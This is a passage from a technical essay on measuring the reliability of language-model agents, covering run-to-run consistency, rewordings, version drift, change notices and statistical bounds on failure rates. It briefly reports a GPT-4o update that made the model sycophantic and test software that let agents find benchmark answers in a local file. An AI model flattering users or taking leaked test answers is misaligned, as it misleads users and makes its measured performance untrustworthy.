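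Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, explains a correction to the outcome-consistency formula. The preprint used a variance estimate that was too large by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs, so any task with mixed results got a negative score, which the software reset to zero. Under the corrected formula, a task that passes four times out of five scores 0.36. The preprint's consistency figures, which other articles may still quote, are therefore too low.

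With the correction, the 15 agents in the tracker score between 0.55 and 0.87 on outcome consistency. Allowing for the five runs, two attempts at the same task ended differently about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and 8% for the most consistent.

Some of this variation comes from the test setup rather than the models. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models ran at their default settings, so ordinary sampling adds variation to their results. Live web pages can change between runs on GAIA, and the simulated customers in tau-bench may word their messages differently each time. The team also had to repair its test software, which had let agents find GAIA's answers in a local file and on websites that host copies of the benchmark. A missing component had also made agents fail every task that used a certain type of spreadsheet.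 A fault like this lowers accuracy but raises measured consistency, because the agent fails those tasks every time.

### Consistency, accuracy and failure-free use

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish accuracy, which concerns how often an agent fails, from reliability, which concerns the nature of its failures. Reliability engineers, by contrast, measure reliability by how often a product fails. An agent that failed every task on every run would have perfect outcome consistency but no reliability in the engineering sense.

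The two senses also differ for the two models at the start of this section. If a user brings five different tasks, drawn independently from the same profile, each model has a 59% chance of completing all five correctly, regardless of its repeatability. Repeatability matters when the same task recurs, for instance when a thousand customers ask the same question about refunds. The first model might give all of them the right answer or all of them a wrong one, while the second would give about a hundred of them a wrong answer.

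Rabanser and colleagues accept that they have not measured the probability of failure-free use. They argue that measuring it requires a clear definition of failure, a known operational profile and fixed operating conditions, and that agents have none of these yet. They present their metrics as a first measurable step towards meeting these requirements, not as a substitute for them. Zhao thinks the engineering concept should stay as it is and that only the modelling gets harder. Zhao's position seems right for a narrow service such as billing support, where a company can define a failed conversation and sample real conversations. But nobody has an operational profile for an agent that may browse any website for any task, so Rabanser and colleagues' objection still applies to such agents.

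The metrics are also less independent of accuracy than the study suggests. A model with average success rate a can't have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)², apart from small-sample effects. This minimum is 0.96 at 99% accuracy, 0.64 at 90%, and 0 at 50%. The least consistent agent in the tracker has an accuracy of 50.3%. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scores 0.80 for consistency, higher than ten other agents, largely because it fails so regularly. This may partly explain the finding that small models are often more consistent.

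The Brier score also depends on accuracy, and equals it for an agent that always claims to be certain. Across the tracker's 15 agents, the rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.88. This is consistent with the finding that reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy. But part of that slow rise comes from how the overall score is built, because it includes robustness to faults, where many agents were already close to the maximum.

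Rabanser and colleagues argue that more capable models would make consistency metrics redundant only if they were perfectly accurate, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They argue that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that benchmark makers will keep producing harder ones. At equal accuracy, an operator can also put safeguards around a fixed set of failures much more easily than around unpredictable ones. In the blog post, they estimate that high-stakes autonomous work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before consistency stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it.

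The point about safeguards is convincing, but the one about harder benchmarks is not, because a company's billing questions don't get harder when researchers write a new test. Accuracy on a fixed job could reach the required level while benchmark scores stay low. The newest models in the study also date from spring 2026, and several generations have followed.

### Rewordings of the same task

People seldom repeat a request word for word. The best-known result on how such variation affects accuracy is now mainly of historical interest. Zhao reports that Sclar and colleagues found gaps of up to 76 percentage points in the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, between prompt formats with the same meaning. Typical gaps were smaller. Format can therefore matter a great deal, but its effect on real failure rates depends on which formats people use.

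Rewording affects recent agents less. In the Princeton tracker, agents' accuracy on reworded tasks was 76% to 96% of their accuracy on the originals, and 84% to 90% for the four most accurate agents. Most leading models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, but several lost more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas a web search can go in the wrong direction and continue that way.

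Comparing average accuracy can hide changes in individual tasks. If an agent fails ten tasks that it used to pass and passes ten that it used to fail, its score for prompt robustness is still a perfect 1. It is also hard to ensure that a rewording leaves the task unchanged. One example in the Princeton paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

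Zhao proposes to treat wording as part of the operational profile. Let K(x | d) be the share of times that users express demand d in the words x, and let q(x) be the probability that the model fails on those words. The failure probability for the demand is then

q(d) = Σ K(x | d) × q(x)

and 1 − q(d) is what Zhao calls local probabilistic robustness. Suppose users phrase a request in one of three ways.

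| Wording | Share of users | Failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Less common | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Rare | 5% | 40% | 2.0% |

The failure probability for this request is 3.2%. Testing only the usual wording would give 1%, and averaging the three wordings equally would give 14%. The rare wording causes nearly two-thirds of the failures.

It is difficult to estimate K, the frequency with which each wording of a request occurs. Zhao suggests looking at how users edit their own requests and at naturally occurring rephrasings, and warns that a high computed similarity between two texts doesn't prove that they ask for the same thing. Where the frequencies are uncertain, testers can report the worst result over a range of plausible ones. If they draw their tasks from real requests and keep the original wording, the overall failure probability already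 includes this variation, so adding it separately would count it twice.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models with both repeated runs and rewordings. Their benchmark has 544 questions that should be easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the same kind of task. Every model answered each question six times, without tools.

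The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the product of the four pass^4 values in a family. It estimates the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions four times. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on this measure.

The last column of the table gives the result if all 16 attempts had failed independently at the model's average rate.

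| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | All 16 attempts in a family | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's scores for one attempt and for four attempts are almost the same, so it behaves much like the model that always fails the same tasks. It gets about 2% of the questions wrong nearly every time, and since each family has four questions, about 8% of families contain one of them. The drop from 98% to 92% therefore reflects these repeated failures, not erratic behavior. Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, is much less predictable from run to run. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model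 never got right and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

A model's failures on one wording of a question are a poor guide to how it will do on the others. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly on all six runs. Different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. The models may share a weakness, or the variant may be harder. Kelly and colleagues checked the variants for errors but tested only the original questions on people, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

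People working alone answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the team had removed those that fewer than three of four people could solve. Nobody asked them the same questions repeatedly, so there is no human consistency figure to compare with the models'.

These percentages don't measure failure rates in ordinary use, because at least one of five models had to fail each original question during development, and at least one of seven had to fail each variant. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, so a service that handles only text should do better than the overall scores suggest. Strict measures also magnify the judge's mistakes, because a correct answer marked wrong in any of the 16 places can fail the whole family.

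The reasoning setting also affected the results. With less reasoning before each answer, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. It dropped 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3 on vision. Gemini 4 Neon, from the same company, hardly changed. A stability figure is therefore incomplete without the reasoning setting.

### The datasheet entry

pass^k is a poor headline figure for a datasheet, because it falls as k rises and few users make exactly k attempts. Rates of disagreement are easier to interpret. The example below uses invented numbers.

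| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Settings | Default temperature, high reasoning, shared servers, no fixed seed |
| Test | 400 tasks from real use, four recorded wordings of each, five runs per wording |
| Failure probability on one attempt | 4% |
| Two runs of the same wording end differently | 3% |
| Runs of two wordings of the same task end differently | 5% |

With a 4% failure rate, attempts at two unrelated tasks would end differently 7.7% of the time (2 × 0.04 × 0.96). Chance differences between runs account for 3 points of this, or 39%. Wording accounts for another 2 points, or 26%, and differences between tasks account for the remaining 35%. Retrying can help only with the variation between runs, and rephrasing the request only with the variation due to wording. If the service later makes its outputs exactly repeatable, the variation between runs will fall to zero, but the failure rate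 may not change.

Testers can measure all of these entries with existing methods. But the 8,000 answers estimate the 4% failure probability only about as precisely as 920 independent trials would, so a tester who mainly wants a precise failure probability should add tasks instead of runs. The wording entry also requires records of how users phrase the same request. A supplier without them could test generated paraphrases, but would have to label the result a stress test, since nobody would know how often real users write that way.

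## Change across model versions and over time

A chip's reliability figure applies to a part number, and a buyer who orders the same number next year expects the same chip. Language models also have names and version numbers, but a supplier can change a service substantially without changing its name. Drift is a change in a service's failure probability over time, whether from a new version, an unannounced change in how the supplier runs the model, or a change in how people use it. A figure measured in March may be wrong in April, and checking it can take thousands of test questions.

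### How chip makers announce changes

Chip makers also change their products, for example by switching to a new material or supplier, and tell customers through a product change notification. JEDEC's *Customer Notification of Product/Process Changes by Solid-State Suppliers* (2011) set out how to classify a change, what the notice should contain and how customers respond. A joint industry standard, J-STD-046, replaced it in 2016, and the current edition is JEDEC's *Customer Notification Standard for Product/Process Changes by Electronic Product Suppliers* (2025).

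Under this system a supplier must announce major changes. According to Texas Instruments' *Product change notification (PCN)*, these are changes that affect a product's form, fit or function, or that harm its quality or reliability. Each notice describes the change, the reason for it, the affected products and the expected impact. The trade association ECIA (2015) lists changes to the design, circuit, tooling, materials, subcontractor, test equipment or test specification. It recommends at least 90 days' notice before the changed product ships.

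Altera's *Quality Policies* sets the same 90-day minimum. Altera announces minor changes, such as new label markings, in an advisory with 30 days' notice or less, and discontinued products in a separate notice. If a customer doesn't reply within the notice period, Altera counts this as acceptance. Chip manufacturers commonly reserve the right in their datasheets to change a part without notice, but according to *Change-Notification Policies of Major Companies*, most major manufacturers still give 60 to 90 days' notice of changes that could affect reliability.

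The notice period gives a customer time to test the changed part, object to it or stock up on the old one. A customer cannot stock up on a hosted language model, but a firm that runs downloaded weights on its own machines can keep them indefinitely.

### What can change under one name

The supplier can change any part of the service configuration while keeping the same name. It may retrain the weights, or quantise them (store them with fewer digits so that the model costs less to run). The supplier may also rewrite the system prompt, adjust the filters or tools, update the serving code, or change the routing, which determines which server, and sometimes which model, handles a request.

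OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually frank accounts of changes that went wrong. The table draws on OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. For Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025, it uses InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and Willison's *9th September 2025* (2025).

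| Service | What changed | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Weights | 24–29 April 2025 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Routing | 5 August–4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Server configuration | 25 August–2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Claude Code | Default reasoning effort | 4 March–7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code | Handling of earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April 2026 | 15 |
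| Claude Code | System prompt | 16–20 April 2026 | 4 |

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year without changing the model's name. One of them made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. One likely cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI ran before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

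Anthropic's faults of 2025 did not involve the model weights. In the worst hour, on 31 August, a routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, though the share of wrong answers may have been much lower. A separate compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of hardware, and InfoQ reports that each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models as late as 12 September.

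The 2026 changes affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but not the API that other developers use to access the same models. The first lowered the default reasoning effort to make the tool faster, and Anthropic reversed it after complaints. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The third was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing found no harm from this instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop.

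Complaints about a service can arise without a large fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, after users said it had got worse. The team found no single cause. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a sampling bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found that Codex did worse the more often it summarised a long conversation to free up space, and that a growing share of sessions involved such summaries. Users with longer conversations could therefore see more failures even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

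Outside researchers began to measure drift in 2023. Zhao recounts that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023). Critics replied that part of the measured decline came from the tests. The newer version put formatting marks around its code, which the test then counted as unable to run. The original arithmetic test used only prime numbers, so a model that changed its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime" would drop from nearly 100% to nearly 0% without losing any ability. *ChatLog* (2023) put the same questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT at daily and monthly intervals, which can reveal changes between named versions. Outsiders still can't see which server or hardware handled a request, so the suppliers' own accounts remain the best evidence about causes.

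### Pinned versions and suppliers' promises

Developers who use a model through an API can usually pin it, which means requesting one fixed version by its identifier. Otherwise, they use a general name that the supplier may redirect to newer weights. Suppliers normally announce a pinned version's retirement date in advance, so pinning delays a change and gives developers time to test the replacement.

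Pinning a model version does not hold the rest of the service constant. The server fault of August 2025 also corrupted answers from Opus 4.1, a specific version whose weights had not changed. A product built around a pinned model, such as Claude Code, can also change.

Users of finished products depend mostly on developers' promises. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, even when they seemed subtle, and to explain the models' known limitations. Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and to introduce risky changes gradually. Neither promise includes a minimum notice period. The chip industry's 90-day notice period would be hard to adopt at the current pace of model releases, since Opus 4.7 arrived in Claude Code about two months after Opus 4.6.

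### What it costs to detect a drop

Suppose a customer wants to know whether a new version has fallen from 95% accuracy to 94%. This looks like a small change, but it means 20% more failures. The number of independent tasks needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real drop of this size four times out of five. Here n comes to about 8,150 tasks per version. Because the difference is squared, a drop of half a point would take about four times as many.

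A paired test, which runs both versions on the same tasks, usually needs fewer. Tasks that both versions pass or both fail say nothing about which is better, so only the tasks with different results count. If d is the share of such tasks, the number needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Tasks on which the two versions' results differ | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 3% | 2,350 |
| 6% | 4,700 |
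| 10.4% (the versions' failures are unrelated) | 8,150 |

Random variation between runs limits how much a paired test can reduce the number of tasks needed. In the invented datasheet entry for stability, two runs of the same wording ended differently 3% of the time even when the version stayed the same. A paired test of that service would therefore need at least about 2,350 tasks, unless the tester ran each task several times and averaged the results.

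Faults that affect few requests are much harder to detect from an average. Suppose that every session hit by a bug like the one in Codex had failed, that the bug affected 0.25% of sessions, and that the normal failure rate was 5%. The overall rate would rise to 5.24%, and detecting that rise would take about 135,000 sessions from before the bug and as many from after it. But an answer that changes language in mid-sentence is a distinctive symptom. If it otherwise never occurs, a search through 1,200 sessions has a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Counting particular kinds of failure therefore adds little work to an overall accuracy test, provided someone knows what to look for. Users' reports help with this, and both companies learned of most of these faults from them.

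### Continuous monitoring

A customer who tests a service every day needs a rule for when to worry. Factories have long used control charts for this. The simplest kind plots the failure rate of each day's sample and raises an alarm when it goes above

p₀ + 3 × √[p₀(1 − p₀) / n]

where p₀ is the normal rate and n the size of the sample. With 400 judged conversations a day and a normal rate of 5%, the limit is 8.3%, or 33 failures. False alarms are rare, at about one in 480 days. But if the true rate rises to 6%, the chart takes 37 days on average to raise an alarm, which is longer than any of the problems in the table of incidents lasted.

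A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small lasting changes sooner because it adds up the evidence from successive days. The tester subtracts 22 from each day's failures, since 22 is halfway between the 20 expected at a 5% rate and the 24 expected at 6%. The tester keeps a running total of these differences and resets it to zero whenever it would go negative. If the alarm level for the total is also set at 22, false alarms are about as rare as before, but the chart detects the rise to 6% in roughly 11 days. The simple chart is still useful for sudden, large faults, so a careful operator would run both.

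Ordinary significance tests don't work for continuous monitoring because they are designed for a single look at the data. If nothing has changed, running a test on fresh data at the 5% level every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Adding new data to the old and testing again produces fewer false alarms, but ten such looks still raise the chance of one from 5% to about 19%. The usual remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and apply a stricter threshold at each. Zhao requires continuous monitoring to account for repeated decisions.

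Repeated testing can also mislead in the supplier's favour. If ten successive versions all have exactly the maximum acceptable failure rate, and each has a 5% chance of passing the acceptance test by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A datasheet should therefore state how many versions the supplier tested before the one that passed.

The judge can drift as well, especially if it is a hosted model. An operator can check for this by regularly having the judge grade the same stored answers. If its verdicts change, the service under test can't be the cause.

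### Whether old evidence counts for a new version

Retesting every version from scratch takes a lot of work, and a new version is often supposed to be an improvement. One argument for relying on the old evidence is that the old version was good enough and the new one is no worse. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much this argument can support when the task and the conditions of use stay the same.

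They start with an assessor who has some confidence that the old system's failure probability is at most a stated value, and some confidence that the new system is no worse. They otherwise assume whatever would make the new system look worst. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 0.1% of demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The probability that both beliefs are true could be as low as 89%, and if either is false, the new system might fail on every demand. Its expected failure probability could then be as high as about 11%.

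A little testing removes most of this pessimism, because a system that always fails can't pass even one test. After 10 tests without a failure, the worst-case expected failure probability falls to 0.51%, and after 1,000 it is 0.104%. But it never goes below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor has said only that the old system was no worse than 0.1% and the new one is no worse than the old. Both might fail exactly 0.1% of the time. To get a lower figure, the assessor must also say how likely it is that the old system was much better than 0.1%.

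Littlewood and colleagues prove that a simpler approach is too optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse than the old one. In this approach, an assessor applies the old system's estimate to the new system and updates it with the new test results.

An invented example shows why. The old version's failure probability is either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability, and the new version passes 500 tests without a failure. Under the simple approach, the new version also fails at either 0.1% or 1%. A 1% version would pass all 500 tests less than 1% of the time, so the assessor nearly rules it out and calculates an expected failure probability of 0.11%. But if the old version failed at 1%, the new version may have improved to 0.35%. It would then pass all 500 tests about 17% of the time and still be much worse than a 0.1% version. Allowing for this raises the expected failure probability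 to 0.16%, because a partly improved version is harder to detect by testing.

The old evidence may also save less testing than hoped. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one needs 100,000 failure-free tests to claim a failure probability of 0.0026%, while a conventional test at 99% confidence needs 175,000. An assessor who is 90% certain needs 100,000 tests to claim 0.011%, while the conventional method needs only about 40,000. The comparison is rough, because one method gives an expected value and the other an upper confidence bound. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) later derived confidence bounds from claims of improvement, and these bounds would suit a datasheet better.

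These results have limited use for language models. They assume that the new system passes every test, but a model that fails on 5% of demands has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. The method makes more sense for rare and severe failures, such as disclosing a customer's account details.

It is also difficult to justify a value for c. For a program with a corrected bug, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious choice, since programmers who try to remove faults succeed more often than they make things worse. They know of nobody who has quantified this belief in practice. A customer could count how many past updates improved its own application, but at the rate GPT-4o was updated in its first year, 20 updates would take about four years.

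A requirement that a new version be "no worse" also has to specify the kind of failure. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Fable 5 but also more questions wrongly, so a customer could reasonably call it better or worse. Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial before OpenAI combined them.

New versions can inherit faults from old ones too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the mentions, and the habit spread to other responses, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training data. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the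 company found the cause, and the habit reappeared in that model. This fault was harmless, but a more serious one could return in the same way, so a customer should keep the tests for faults that a supplier says it has fixed.

When ordinary failures occur at a rate of a few percent, running a fresh test will usually take less work than building a defensible argument that the new version is no worse. Old results still help in planning that test, and the old tasks can be reused for a paired comparison if the supplier keeps both versions available long enough.

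### Validity date and retest triggers

A language model doesn't wear out, so the validity date of its reliability figure has to reflect how often the supplier changes the service. GPT-4o received a major update about every ten weeks in its first year, so a figure valid for twelve months would have covered several different sets of weights. About two months is a reasonable limit for an unpinned service like this. The figure for a pinned version could stay valid until the version's retirement date, as long as daily monitoring raises no alarm.

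Zhao recommends recording the versions of the service, the operational profile and the judging procedure separately, along with a review date and the changes that require an earlier retest. Recording them separately saves work because some changes leave part of the evidence valid.

| Trigger | What to redo |
|---|---|
| New weights or quantisation | Full test, paired with the old version if it is still available |
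| New system prompt, reasoning setting, tools or filters | Paired test on the same tasks |
| New hardware, routing or serving code | Paired test, with separate results for each type of hardware if possible |
| New judge or definition of failure | Grade the stored answers again |
| Different mix of demands | Reweight the existing results, and test any new domains |
| Alarm from monitoring | Suspend the figure until someone finds the cause |

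A customer can act on the triggers in the first three rows only if the supplier announces the change. The datasheet should therefore say which changes the supplier has agreed to announce and how far ahead. Without such an agreement, daily monitoring is needed instead, and the datasheet should state the smallest rise in the failure rate that the monitoring can detect and how many days detection takes.

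## When a figure can be measured and when it can only be bounded

A tester who runs a language model on 1,000 demands and sees 50 failures can estimate its failure probability. If there are no failures, the tester knows only that the probability is likely to be small, but can still publish an upper confidence bound, as a chip maker does when all its parts survive testing in the oven. Many entries in a model's datasheet will have to be upper bounds, especially those for rare and serious failures.

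### Tests without failures

If the failure probability is p and the n demands in a test are independent draws from the operational profile, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the tester looks for the p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3.0 / n

If a model handles 300 demands without a failure, we can claim with 95% confidence that its probability of failure per demand is less than 1%. With 3,000 demands and no failures, we can claim less than 0.1%. The bound is 3.0 divided by the number of demands, where 3.0 is −ln(0.05). For 99% confidence, the 3.0 becomes −ln(0.01), or 4.6. Component life tests use the same calculation with device-hours in place of demands.

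A few answers without a failure put only a loose upper bound on the failure probability. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), models answered each safety prompt three times, and 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure. By the exact formula, three answers without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above 63% for that prompt.

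*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports that if a model responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand, a benchmark of 313 prompts will find no harmful responses 73% of the time, and one of 520 prompts will find none 59% of the time. Finding none in 520 prompts still supports an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful responses. For 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of the eight benchmarks reviewed, the bound is 0.14%. Developers could publish such bounds without running any further tests.

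### The table in IEC 61508

Annex D of IEC 61508-7, the statistical annex that Ladkin and Littlewood criticised, lists how much failure-free use supports each safety integrity level. These are the figures from the 2010 edition as Daniels and Tudor reproduce them.

| Level | Failure probability per demand | Demands, 95% | Demands, 99% | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours, 95% | Hours, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
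| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 460 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 460,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 46 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 460 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

All but one of the figures come from applying 3.0/n or 4.6/n to the strict end of each band. Level 2, for example, requires 4,600 demands to support a failure probability below one in a thousand at 99% confidence. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the more exact number of 4,602 and notes that it assumes a perfect judging procedure and test demands that occur as often as they do in real use.

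The odd one out is the 460,000 hours for level 1 at 99% confidence. Higher confidence can't require less evidence, yet the figure for 95% is 3 million hours. The pattern gives 4.6 million, so the cell has almost certainly lost a factor of ten. (By coincidence, 460,000 hours would still support a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the lenient end of the level 1 band.)

Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, uses the lenient end of each band, so his figures are ten times lower than those in Annex D. For level 2 at 99% confidence, he asks for 460 demands, not 4,600. (His table for demands also mislabels the rows for levels 3 and 4 as level 1.) That is enough to show that a program belongs in the band. The Annex D figure includes a large margin, since a program with a failure probability of 0.9% meets the level 2 target but would almost never complete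 4,600 demands without failing. Ladkin also notes that the standard sets its numerical targets for complete safety functions, which always include hardware, and not for software alone.

This table can't be used for a language model with an ordinary error rate. If the model has a 2% chance of failing on each demand, its chance of completing even 460 demands without a failure is about one in 10,000.

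### When failures do occur

Daniels and Tudor list it as a severe limitation of statistical testing that a single failure means starting again. That is true if someone then changes the program. If nobody does, the tester can keep the result and use the exact binomial bound, which is the p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in n demands has dropped to 5%:

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

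When failures are rare this is close to half the chi-squared value in the chip makers' formula, divided by n.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Demands needed to show less than 0.1% | Bound relative to the estimate k/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | – |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 | 4.7 times |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 | 2.6 times |
| 10 | 17/n | 17,000 | 1.7 times |
| 100 | 118/n | 118,000 | 1.2 times |

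The last column depends almost entirely on the number of failures, so a test of 100,000 demands with one failure is no more precise, in relative terms, than a test of 1,000 with one failure. An estimate starts to be worth publishing alongside the bound at about ten failures.

In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, an estimated rate of 3.6% with an exact 95% interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. One of the models, Claude, had 3 failures in 90 cases. Its estimated rate is similar, at 3.3%, but the interval is wider, from 0.7% to 9.4%. The interval is two-sided, with 2.5% in each tail, so a model with a failure probability of 9.4% would produce three or fewer failures in 90 cases 2.5% of the time.

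Many published intervals use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂) / n]

where p̂ is the observed failure rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on thousands of simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies. (CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.) With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend two alternatives that performed well: the Wilson interval, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. They consider the exact interval safe but wider than necessary. The table applies all four methods to tests of 90 cases.

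| Method | No failures in 90 | 3 failures in 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 0% to 0% | −0.4% to 7.0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 4.1% | 1.1% to 9.3% |
| Exact | 0% to 4.0% | 0.7% to 9.4% |
| Bayesian | 0.03% to 4.0% | 1.2% to 9.3% |

The 92.5% overstates how well the normal formula works for reliable models, because Bowyer and colleagues averaged over accuracies from 0 to 100%. A model that fails 1% of the time will get a perfect score on a 100-question test 37% of the time. The formula then gives a zero-width interval at 100%, which excludes the true accuracy of 99%.

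### Results that aren't independent

All these formulas assume independent trials, but benchmark questions often come in groups. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will fail several of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction from the social sciences called the clustered standard error:

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)]

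SE is the usual standard error, s_i is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If the model tends to pass or fail the questions in a group together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

The effective sample size, n × (SE / SE_clustered)², is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision. The last column of the table is calculated from Miller's results for Anthropic's models.

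| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error relative to usual | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (each problem in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but provides nearly three times as much information. The number of questions is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, so a datasheet should also state the effective sample size. *evalci* (2026), a software library, automates the correction using only decades-old statistical methods.

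Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature to make its scores less noisy. In one of his examples, a true/false test, this triples the variance between questions, which repeated runs can't average out. Lowering the temperature also changes the service configuration, so the scores would apply to a different product.

The clustered formula fails when a test is small or has no failures. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered tests, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage. With no failures, the formula gives an error of zero, and the data contain no information about how strongly failures cluster. A cautious tester can then count groups instead of demands. If 300 customers each have ten conversations and no conversation fails, the bound on the failure rate is 3.0/300, or 1%, because in the worst case each customer's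 conversations all succeed or all fail. Treating the 3,000 conversations as independent would give 0.1%.

### The limit on test time

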